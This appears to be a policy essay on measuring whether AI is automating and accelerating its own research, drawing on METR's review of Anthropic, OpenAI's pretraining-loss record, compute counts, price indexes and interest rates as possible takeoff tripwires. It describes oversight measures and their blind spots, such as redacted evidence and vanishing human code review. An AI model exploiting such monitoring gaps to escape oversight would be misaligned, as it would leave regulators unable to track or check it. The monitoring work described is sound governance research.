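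The count is best suited to the chip loop, because it rises when chips get faster as well as when factories make more of them. But it would probably show a surge in demand late, because new chip factories take years to build. Sevilla points out in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for AI output already appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. A shortage can therefore hide an acceleration in demand, as it can with electricity. Records of the components that go into AI chips would give slightly more warning, because Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* assigns memory and other parts to the quarter in which manufacturers use them, before the finished chips go on sale.

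A takeoff driven by robots would affect the count only if the robots relied on data centres. Chips inside the robots might not be included, just as chips for self-driving cars aren't. A takeoff driven by software would not show up in the count if the software ran on existing hardware. Figures for the leading developers' computing might give some warning, but only if those companies acquired more of it as their research sped up.

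Even steady growth would become significant if it lasted long enough. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1% of world output. If it kept growing at about its recent rate of 70% a year, it would exceed $8 trillion in 2030, roughly 8% of today's world output. Investors could hardly finance that unless AI was already earning enormous sums or making the whole economy grow much faster. A nine-month doubling time is compatible with an investment boom in 2026, but in 2030 it would be strong evidence of a takeoff.

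## Measuring whether AI is replacing researchers and speeding up research

In a takeoff that began with software, the earliest evidence would be in AI companies' own records of their staff, spending and progress. A regulator would need to know both what goes into research and what comes out, because a company can automate much of its research and gain little speed, or speed up for reasons unrelated to automation.

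### Staff, time, computing and money

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking research automation. Four measure inputs to research, and companies already hold most of the data.

| Input | What it records | Who holds the data | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | Number and seniority of AI researchers in each team | Personnel departments, with some traces on LinkedIn | Can rise during automation and fall for lack of funding |
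| Time allocation | Hours spent on coding, experiments, meetings, directing AI and checking its work | Usually nobody, until a company installs tracking software | Hours on a task don't show how much a researcher achieved |
| Division of computing | Operations used for training, experiments, running AI inside the company and serving customers | Teams that schedule and pay for computing | Companies sort the same job into different categories |
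| Capital share of research spending | Computing costs as a percentage of all research costs | Finance departments | Rises with bigger training runs or more expensive chips |

The headcount should leave out lawyers, sales staff and people who build products on top of existing models, since their numbers depend mostly on the size of the business. Chan and colleagues would also record how much researchers' performance varies, because the gap may grow if some people use AI much better than others. But research performance is hard to measure, since someone who appears to achieve nothing for a year may be close to a breakthrough.

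An AI system could measure how researchers spend their time by classifying what is on their screens. If they spent fewer hours writing code and designing experiments, and more hours directing AI systems and checking their output, that would be strong evidence of automation. The software would miss thinking done away from the computer, and staff may object to the surveillance. A change in the company's priorities could also shift researchers' hours without any automation.

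The most informative comparison within a company's computing is between what it uses to run AI for its own research and what it uses to run AI for customers. If internal use grows much faster, AI is probably doing more of the research, whereas if both double, the company may just be growing. A slump in customer demand would also change the ratio. Companies guard these figures closely, and in 2024 many stopped disclosing how much computing they used for pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training.

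The capital share is the easiest of the four to calculate, since companies already track research costs for their budgets and taxes.

Chan and colleagues mention a broader version from Trammell, the "network-adjusted" capital share, which measures how far AI research could sustain itself without human labour anywhere in its supply chain, including chip factories and power plants. It is more relevant to the machine loop, but no company has the data to calculate it alone.

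Surveys of staff are cheaper than any of these measures but less reliable. Anthropic used one in its February 2026 risk report to help argue that its model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, reviewed the report and agreed with its conclusion, but found that the survey provided little evidence for it. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people find it hard to judge how much AI helps them. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". In a later survey, which METR (2026) described in July, 4 of 18 respondents thought a new Anthropic model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the tools around it. If one respondent changed their answer, that result would move by almost six percentage points.

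Anthropic also publishes estimates of how much research work its AI does. The September paper by Chan and colleagues on a possible intelligence explosion reports that the share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. At this level, AI does most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the work, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work. These estimates are the most direct published measure of automation, but they depend on how Anthropic divides research into tasks and weights each one. Bodkin and colleagues point out that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, which publishes similar figures, has proposed values of these metrics that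 would trigger limits on research.

### Why headcount would fall late

A company that is automating its research may employ more researchers until the automation is nearly complete, because AI can make each researcher more valuable. Suppose a research project consists of ten tasks that take equal time, and AI learns to do nine of them almost instantly. A researcher can then spend the whole day on the tenth task and finish ten times as many projects, which gives the company good reason to hire more researchers. If AI then learns the tenth task, the company no longer needs any of them.

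The arithmetic is the same for any share of the work:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − automated share of the work)

Automating half the work doubles the speed of research, automating 90% multiplies it by 10, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. The last step adds only nine percentage points to the automated share but makes research ten times faster. Chan and colleagues warn that automating the final bottleneck, which might be the choice of research direction, could greatly accelerate progress while hardly changing their metrics. The multiples above exaggerate the gain because they leave out the time AI takes to do its tasks and the time spent waiting for experiments, but they show why a government shouldn't wait for layoffs before acting.

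Layoffs can also cause false alarms, since companies dismiss researchers when they run short of funding or change strategy. Headcount is therefore more useful for interpreting other indicators than as a tripwire on its own.

### A budget with flat staff numbers

Suppose a company employs 1,000 researchers for three years and pays each $1 million a year. It doubles its spending on research computing every year and uses a growing share of that computing to run AI systems that do research. The example leaves out all other costs.

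| Year | Researchers | Pay | Training and experiments | Running AI for research | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | $1.0 billion | $0.9 billion | $0.1 billion | 50% |
| 2 | 1,000 | $1.0 billion | $1.5 billion | $0.5 billion | 67% |
| 3 | 1,000 | $1.0 billion | $2.0 billion | $2.0 billion | 80% |

Headcount hasn't changed, although the company now spends 20 times as much on automated research as in the first year. The rising capital share doesn't prove that the company has automated anything, because a competitor that put all its additional computing into larger training runs would have the same capital share each year. To tell the two companies apart, an observer would need to know how each divides its computing.

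Price changes can also distort the capital share. If renting chips had cost 50% more in the first year, the share would have been 60% instead of 50%, with the same people doing the same research. If researchers' pay had doubled by the third year, the share would have been 67% instead of 80%. Rising pay is the more worrying distortion for a tripwire, because pay could well rise as AI makes each researcher more valuable. The capital share would then understate automation at the time the tripwire was most needed.

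The share also makes automation look as if it is slowing down. It rises by 17 points and then by 13, and would rise by only 9 in a fourth year of the same pattern, even though the company's spending on computing per dollar of pay doubles each year, from $1 to $2 to $4. A regulator should therefore track the ratio of computing spending to pay, which has no ceiling at 100%, and separately count the computing used to run AI for research.

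### Why more code doesn't mean more research

Companies often measure progress in automation by how much code their staff produce. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, notes that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job, but calculates that coding agents have more than doubled each researcher's output if a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. The assumption about the value of a line is hard to check, because an AI system can easily write 300 lines where a person would have written 100.

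Activity can grow much faster than results. Suppose AI lets a team write three times as much code, but people must check all of it before release and can check only 20% more than before. A tripwire set at a doubling of coding activity would fire, even though the team could release only 20% more software.

Human review of code already appears to be under strain. Bodkin and colleagues found that in leading open-source AI projects, the volume of code had grown while review comments per line had fallen. Anthropic predicts that human review will become the bottleneck if people can't read code as quickly as its Claude models write it. A company could remove that bottleneck by no longer reading the code, which would raise output but let more errors through.

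### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best attempt so far to measure whether research has sped up. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes how METR did it. Between August 12 and October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test results, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use AI for free, mostly to analyse the data.

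METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method behind the index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It places AI models and tests on a single scale. A model scores highly if it does well on difficult tests, and a test counts as difficult if capable models do badly on it. Researchers can therefore compare models that have never taken the same test, which is useful because new models soon get nearly everything right on old tests.

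After October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that it may be lower because the earlier scores of Anthropic's models were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

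METR guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI, but stressed that this estimate was very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also found that AI couldn't yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers reported "signs of life". Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

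Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any nonpublic information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR was free to state its overall conclusions and to say where they depended on redacted evidence. But Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and other research before METR had reached any conclusion. A regulator that relied on voluntary access could lose an indicator in the same way.

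### A change of pace with several explanations

An acceleration at one company doesn't necessarily mean that a takeoff has begun. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its own index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time that developers introduced reasoning models. These models work through a problem at length before they answer, and developers train them with large amounts of reinforcement learning. AI agents weren't yet good enough at research to have caused the acceleration.

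The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), argues that Anthropic may have gone through the same change as OpenAI, a year and a half later. The frontier sped up in 2024 because OpenAI's models improved faster, while Anthropic's stayed on their earlier trend. Anthropic's models then sped up by about as much in late 2025. Each company's pace of improvement therefore doubled once, and reasoning training could have caused both doublings. METR partly agrees, since it thinks causes other than AI probably influenced the late 2025 acceleration.

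A one-time jump combined with a smaller acceleration could also explain METR's data. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the data and found that they fit a sudden gain from Mythos, a new family of larger models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. METR had argued against a jump on its own, but not against this combination. The data cover too few models to settle the question.

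If Anthropic has only caught up with OpenAI's training methods, its progress should continue at the new speed, but if AI is speeding up the research that produces better AI, progress should keep accelerating. A government could tell which is happening by repeating METR's measurement every few months, and a takeoff tripwire should require at least two successive increases in speed.

Measured progress also depends on which tests are used. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in four measures of AI capability and found it in three. The exception was a set of programming problems that gave models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers hadn't focused on in recent training. Tests with clear right answers are also the easiest to use in reinforcement learning, so progress on them may be faster than progress on ordinary research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are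 improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Pretraining loss doesn't wear out in this way. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of a text. Loss is a measure of how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen:

loss = average of −log(probability that the model gave to the piece that actually came next)

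A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Researchers also express loss as perplexity, the number of equally likely options that would leave a model just as uncertain. A model with a perplexity of 4 does as well as someone choosing at random among four options, one of which is right. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity.

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record, which covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, wrote that publishing it would give competitors a clearer idea of OpenAI's position, but that the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

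Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the record for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the break and 14% a year afterwards. Standard scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as developers use more computing and data, would have suggested a slowdown.

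The ratio of seven is high partly because the earlier decline was slow. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. If loss had fallen by 0.05 a year in that period, the recent decline would have been only about three times as fast.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, considers this the explanation to beat. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. It then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used computing capacity that it had been unable to exploit before. All of this could have happened through ordinary human effort. If so, the rapid decline should end once OpenAI has used up the backlog. The period since February is too short to show whether it will.

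The measurement itself may also be unreliable. The sample of code is small, and between GPT-4 and GPT-4o OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens, which can affect the loss unless corrected for. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve might be an artefact, though the blog Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this.

Even a perfect record of pretraining would miss much of the progress in AI, because reinforcement learning comes later. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A tripwire based on loss would have missed the acceleration of 2024. In 2026, by contrast, loss broke sharply from its trend while broader indexes of capability did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet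 och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that this gap arises because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, though METR had reviewed the idea less thoroughly than its usual research.

Pachocki proposed using loss, along with other measurements, to set shared limits. Developers would promise not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. In December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing the company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit, including that it leaves out reinforcement learning. Lorica explains that companies that reached the limit would have a reason to do more reinforcement learning, and could spend the wait finding better ways to train.

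Loss also varies with the text sample and with how a model divides text into pieces, so one company's figure isn't directly comparable with another's. A regulator could instead compare each company only with its own past results, provided the company kept using the same sample and kept it out of its models' training data.

### Separating automation from computing, staff and data

A faster decline in loss or rise in test scores doesn't show what caused it, since the company may have bought more computing, hired more researchers or found better data. Separating these causes takes different comparisons, most of which nobody outside the companies can make.

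To isolate the effect of computing, a company can measure how much less computing a new method needs to match an old one's score. But the result depends on the size of the training run. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison in which transformers, the design behind today's language models, were 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in a small training run and 26 times as efficient in one 30 times larger. If a company adopts such a method while expanding its training runs, the measured software gain includes improvements that were possible only because of the extra computing.

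In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) thinks this error is usually small in practice. He guesses that companies compare their methods every few months, and training runs don't grow much in that time. He wants companies to publish the measurements so others can check.

To isolate the effect of data, a company can test the new method and the new data separately. Suppose these are the amounts of computing needed to reach a fixed score:

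| | Old data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 100 | 80 |
| New method | 50 | 40 |

The new method halves the computing needed, the new data reduces it by a fifth, and together they make training 2.5 times as efficient. These figures still don't show how much of the gain came from AI, which may have written the new data or discovered the new method.

Staff numbers provide a simple check on whether hiring, rather than AI, explains faster progress. If a company's progress doubled in speed while its research staff also doubled, AI might have contributed nothing, but hiring is an unlikely explanation if staff grew by only a tenth. The count has to cover only the teams that produced the gains.

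The best evidence on AI's own contribution would come from experiments in which a company randomly assigns similar research tasks to people working with AI, people working without it, and AI working alone. Chan and colleagues recommend such comparisons but note that skilled participants are expensive and that the choice of tasks affects the result. These comparisons also measure only individual tasks. A team that finishes each experiment's code in half the time may still wait just as long for chips to run it.

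METR had to combine such clues by judgement. Its figures also show why a threshold must specify whether it covers the total speed-up or only the part caused by AI. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). A company could therefore be very close to a threshold of two for total speed but well below the same threshold for the speed-up caused by AI.

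### How little time might follow the first doubling

The September paper by Chan and colleagues indicates how quickly progress could accelerate once AI had fully automated its own research. This depends on the "returns to research effort" (r), roughly how many times software quality doubles when research effort doubles. With full automation, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1.

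Chan and colleagues use estimates of r from three areas of AI research, which range from 1.2 to 1.9. They start from a doubling time of 4.5 months for the efficiency of training software. Each later doubling takes only 76% as long as the one before:

4.5 months + 3.4 months + 2.6 months = 10.5 months

After these three doublings, progress is a little over twice as fast as at the start. After about 17 months, it is more than ten times as fast. A tripwire that fired when speed doubled would leave a government less than seven months before progress was ten times as fast. If companies reported only once a year, that whole period could pass between two reports.

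The calculation assumes that nothing else, such as a shortage of computing for experiments, holds research back. The estimates of r are also very uncertain. In two of the three areas, the 90% range extends below 1, so progress might fade instead. Past software gains coincided with rapid growth in computing, which probably makes the estimates too high, but most of them ignore improvements made after pretraining, which could make them too low.

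Better estimates would require companies to break down their research spending into people, computing for experiments and computing for running automated researchers. A regulator would need much the same breakdown to interpret the capital share. It would be valuable even before full automation, because it would show how much warning a given threshold could provide.

### Anthropic's own threshold

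Anthropic's safety policy already has a threshold for research acceleration. The version that Chan and colleagues quoted in March described it as compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". The threshold applies whether the company observes such a speed-up or expects one.

Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a doubling. A private version, which METR read, was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the overall factor exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)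 agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

On November 10, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones, so the announcement is not evidence that AI has already doubled the speed of Anthropic's research.

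A response that waits for a measured speed-up could come too late, so it makes sense to act on an expectation, just as the Maeslant Barrier closes on a forecast. But anyone can compare the Dutch forecasts with the water level afterwards, while Anthropic's forecasts are among the details that METR saw and couldn't publish. Anthropic decided for itself when its expectations were strong enough to act on, and a less cautious company with the same evidence could have decided that they weren't.

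The baseline is also open to dispute. METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, but the threshold's baseline is 2018–2024. On Epoch AI's index, frontier progress was almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. A company that had only kept up with the frontier since then could therefore be close to the threshold on the older baseline but show no acceleration on METR's. A public tripwire would need a baseline fixed in advance and an estimate from an independent body with access to the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

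## Reading the prices of particular goods, computing and borrowing

Most of the evidence from inside AI companies is secret, but their prices are public. A takeoff that reached customers would make some goods much cheaper and others much more expensive. It could also raise interest rates years in advance if investors expected it.

Tracking a single price avoids the problem of chain-weighting, because nobody has to decide how much weight to give translation relative to haircuts. General inflation also hardly matters when the price change is large. If the price of translating a document falls from $200 to $20 in a year while other prices rise by 3%, the fall is 90% before adjusting for inflation and 90.3% after. It is harder to make sure that the price is still for the same thing.

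### Pricing light instead of lamps

A candle, a gas lamp and an electric bulb are different products, so an index that follows the price of each one misses what people gain by switching. In *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, Nordhaus (1996) instead priced the light itself, in lumen-hours. A burning candle gives off about 13 lumen-hours an hour, according to the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*.

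cost of light = (price of energy ÷ light per unit of energy) + cost of the lamp per unit of light

Human Progress cites Nordhaus's figures of about 14 lumens per watt for ordinary electric bulbs in 1990 and about 68 for compact fluorescent bulbs in 1992. If electricity costs 20 cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity for 1,000 lumen-hours costs 1.4 cents with the ordinary bulb and 0.3 cents with the fluorescent one. Excluding the cost of the bulbs, the price of light falls by almost four fifths while the price of electricity stays the same.

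Nordhaus found that traditional indexes had overstated the growth in the price of light by a factor of 900 to 1,600 since the start of the nineteenth century. Our World in Data's *Light at Night* reports that the price of a million lumen-hours in the United Kingdom fell from about £34,000 in the 1300s to £2.15 in 2023, both in 2000 prices.

No takeoff followed the fall in the price of light. Econlife (2018) reports that a typical middle-class urban household spent about 4% of its income on lighting in 1800 and less than 1% in the 1990s. But Jeff Tsao and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, cited in the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Understanding Economic Growth* (2014), calculated that lighting has stayed a constant fraction of GDP, because people use more of it as it gets cheaper. Light's share of spending didn't grow in either account. Transistors became cheaper much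 faster than light did, and they didn't cause a takeoff either.

### How fast a fixed level of AI gets cheaper

AI companies charge for tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, but what customers want is a finished task:

cost of a task = price per token × tokens needed

Token prices alone can mislead because a model with cheap tokens may need many more of them to do the same task. Median prices can also mislead because the mix of models on sale changes. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) puts the median price of a million tokens at about $30 in early 2023 and under $0.50 in early 2026. But input prices ranged from $0.01 to $150, so the median could fall just because companies released more small models.

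In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) held quality fixed by finding the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model did as well for $0.0004 a question. Across all the tests, the cost of a fixed score fell 13-fold a year, ranging from 7- to 10-fold for games to 16- to 19-fold for mathematics.

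*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates how fast the cost of running a test fell among models with the same score. It calculates each model's cost by multiplying the number of tokens used by the lowest available price per token. For the models that offered the best performance for the money, the cost fell 5- to 10-fold a year. On science questions, it fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of scores but only 1.7-fold in the lowest.

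The closest thing to an official price index comes from Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*. Zhu combined 4,605 test scores into a single capability scale, matched it to list prices, and estimated this relationship:

log(price per token) = constant + (value of capability × capability) + effect of the month

The month effects show how the price changes when capability stays the same. Statisticians have long adjusted computer prices in a similar way. Conversable Economist describes a US index in which the price of a computer with fixed characteristics fell by three quarters between 2005 and 2018, although the prices shoppers paid didn't fall that much.

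| Estimate | What stays fixed | Period | Yearly fall in price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye | Test score, by the cheapest route | Since 2023 | 13-fold (92%) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Test score, best-value models | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5- to 10-fold (80–90%) |
| Zhu, adjusted for quality | Capability, price per token | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold (40%) |
| Zhu, without adjustment | The same model | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.1-fold (7%) |

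The estimates differ partly because Roodman and Bye follow whichever model is cheapest, while Zhu averages over everything for sale. Zhu also measures the price of tokens instead of tasks. Zhu tried to measure the price of a completed task, but couldn't establish whether it had fallen because the token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026.

A tripwire would need to detect when prices start falling faster, which is hard to see in price data. Zhu's index fell in steps as new models came out, and two months accounted for half the total change. It didn't fall at all from January to July 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before during a period that overlaps with those months, so list prices can stay flat while research accelerates.

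The average rate of decline also depends on which levels of performance researchers include. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a newly reached score falls by 66% a quarter at first, but by only 32% a quarter two years later. An index that kept adding new levels would fall faster than one that followed only the old levels. A regulator could avoid this by comparing levels at the same age, for example by checking whether costs fell faster in the first year for scores first reached in 2026 than for those first reached in 2025.

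Leaked test questions are another problem, since training on them inflates a model's score. Zhu found signs consistent with this in six of the ten tests that link older models to newer ones. Dropping those six tests barely changed the ranking of models but reduced the estimated price fall from 40–59% a year to 29–32%, depending on how Zhu treated errors in the scores. A price index requires a measure of how much better one model is than another, which a ranking doesn't provide.

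Meanwhile, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the leading models on these tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. A company that always buys the newest model could see its bill grow even as the price of matching an older model's performance falls close to zero.

Some of the price falls may also be temporary. Nils Lehr, a reader commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, points out that investors have allowed AI companies to run large losses, so customers may be paying less than the service costs. A regulator could check this by comparing the price of a task with the cost of renting the chips to perform it. Zhu's list prices could instead understate a price fall, because they leave out private discounts that may have grown.

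### Collapses in the price of ordinary services

AI is only an input to other services. If cheaper AI were transforming the economy, the prices of services such as translation, routine programming and graphic design should fall too.

Ordinary price statistics could easily miss this. Zhu notes that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics prices software for consumers by following the same products over time. That method showed a fall of only 7% for AI. A similar index for translation would keep tracking an agency that still charged 15 cents a word, even as its customers left for a new one that charged 2 cents.

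Early evidence from freelancing shows a small effect. The economists Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou found in 2023 that, after ChatGPT's release, freelance writers on a large online marketplace took on about 2% fewer jobs a month and earned about 5% less, or roughly 3% less per job. But the finding predates AI agents, and it measures earnings, which also depend on which jobs people choose to outsource.

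A regulator could get better evidence by using Nordhaus's method. Every quarter it would pay a random sample of suppliers to do the same few kinds of job: translating a 2,000-word contract, fixing a fault in a small online shop, and drawing a set of icons. Experts who didn't know which supplier had done the work would judge whether it was acceptable, and the regulator would publish the median price of the work that passed. It would have to change the details of each job every time, so that suppliers couldn't reuse old work, but keep the difficulty the same.

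Tracking the price of fixed jobs also solves a problem with free products. Suppose people buy 90 easy translations at $50 each and 10 hard ones at $300, an average of $75. If a free chatbot takes over all the easy work, the average price of paid translations rises to $300, so the statistics would show prices quadrupling even though most translation had become free.

The price should include the cost of checking the work. Suppose a human translation costs $200, while an AI translation costs $1 plus $30 for someone to check it. Switching to AI cuts the total to $31, but if the AI then becomes ten times cheaper, the total falls only to $30.10. Mira, another reader of Roodman and Bye's article, calls the cost of checking the "price of trust" and expects it to fall much more slowly than the price of AI. If the price of translation collapsed again after years at around $30, checking would have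 become much cheaper or buyers would have stopped paying for it. This second collapse would be stronger evidence than the first that machines were replacing people.

### Telling a takeoff from a cheap gadget

A falling price is more significant when total spending on the good rises as a share of the economy, and when the price falls spread to goods whose cost used to consist mostly of labour. Spending is price multiplied by quantity, so it rises only if people buy enough extra to outweigh the lower price. These invented figures compare two possible outcomes of the same collapse in the price of AI:

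| | At the start | Two years later: cheap gadget | Two years later: possible takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a fixed AI task | $1.00 | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Tasks sold | 10 billion | 50 billion | 400 billion |
| Spending on AI tasks | $10 billion | $5 billion | $40 billion |
| Price of a contract review | $500 | $490 | $120 |
| Price of a tonne of copper | $10,000 | $10,100 | $9,500 |

In the last column, the contract review becomes much cheaper because labour made up 80% of its cost, and machines now do that work for a twentieth of the price:

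new price = (20% × $500) + (80% × $500 ÷ 20) = $100 + $20 = $120

The price of copper hardly changes because much less of its cost is labour that AI can replace. A regulator could check for this pattern across hundreds of goods by comparing each price change with labour's share of the cost. Services that depend on human labour normally become more expensive relative to manufactured goods, as Baumol described, so a reversal across many services would be striking. A recession can also push down the price of labour-intensive work, but people then tend to buy less of it, so the regulator should also track the amount of work sold.

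AI already meets the conditions on price and spending. According to OpenAI, its annualized revenue rose from about $6 billion at the end of 2024 to more than $20 billion a year later, while the cost of a fixed level of performance fell steeply. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, described cheaper tokens as a worry for the boom. Lower prices would reduce revenue if customers didn't buy enough additional tokens to compensate, but so far customers have done so.

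Chips passed the same two tests in the twentieth century, when they became vastly cheaper and still grew to almost 1% of US GDP. By comparison, OpenAI's revenue at the end of 2025 was less than 0.1%. The spread to labour-intensive goods is therefore what can distinguish a takeoff from another successful technology, but the data on it are the weakest.

Adding up AI companies' revenue would overstate spending on AI. When a law firm pays for an AI tool, the toolmaker may pass some of the money to Anthropic, and Anthropic may pass some of that to a cloud company. The same dollar then appears in three companies' revenue. The total should include only what the law firm paid.

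Requiring higher spending could also mean missing a takeoff. Trammell gives the example of digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales*, which anyone can now open for free in any number of browser windows. Spending on copies didn't explode along with the supply, because readers moved on to new books. If AI services became abundant in the same way, their share of spending could fall during a takeoff. Higher spending should therefore count as supporting evidence but not be required.

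Translation prices might not fall much if one company had the only AI capable of replacing translators. It could charge slightly less than a translator and profit from its lower costs. The warning would then come from the company's profit margins and the number of translations it sold.

### The price of whatever stays scarce

If AI became cheap, companies would compete for the chips, memory, transformers and grid-connected land it depends on, and the prices of these inputs would rise until suppliers caught up.

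Chip rental is probably the most informative of these prices, because it reflects what an hour of machine work is worth. A chip that costs $30,000 and rents for $2 an hour would pay for itself in about 20 months if it were always busy, before electricity and other running costs. If better software let the same chip do work worth $50 an hour, customers would bid up the rent. At $6 an hour, the chip would pay for itself in about seven months, and buyers would want more chips. The rental price could therefore rise during a software takeoff even if the number of chips and their electricity use barely changed.

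The rent for one type of chip, such as the H100, would normally fall over time as newer chips do more for each dollar. A sustained rise would be notable, but it could also come from a factory fire, new export controls or customers hoarding chips. If the number of chips in use is growing quickly while rents rise, demand is probably outrunning supply, whereas falling deliveries make a supply disruption more likely.

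Electricity markets show how strong such a signal can be and how hard it is to interpret. PJM, a grid operator in the eastern US, pays power plants for promising to be available, at a price set by auction. The price for most of its area rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to $270 for 2025–26. Data centres contributed to the rise, but so did plant closures and new rules for judging each plant's reliability. The price for 2026–27 was $329, the maximum PJM allowed, so it could not reflect any further increase in scarcity.

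Memory prices have long gone through booms and slumps, so a single year's rise is weak evidence of a takeoff. Few large transformers and data-centre sites are sold, and buyers negotiate most of these sales privately, so one desperate developer can move the average price. Land prices also depend on interest rates. Investors who expect a takeoff may expect higher rents from land but also demand a higher return, which reduces what they will pay for it today.

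### Interest rates as a forecast

The prices above mostly reflect demand that already exists, whereas long-term interest rates depend on what investors expect years from now. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that they should rise if investors expect transformative AI. Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has little reason to save and good reason to borrow. With more borrowers and fewer savers, the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation, has to rise. A simple version of the standard formula is:

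real interest rate = impatience + (k × expected growth) + yearly risk of extinction

Here k measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. With k at 1, impatience at 1% a year and no fear of extinction, growth of 2% a year implies a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% implies 31%. The risk of extinction also raises the rate, because a lender gains nothing from a loan if nobody is alive to repay it. A high rate could therefore mean that investors expect rapid growth or fear extinction.

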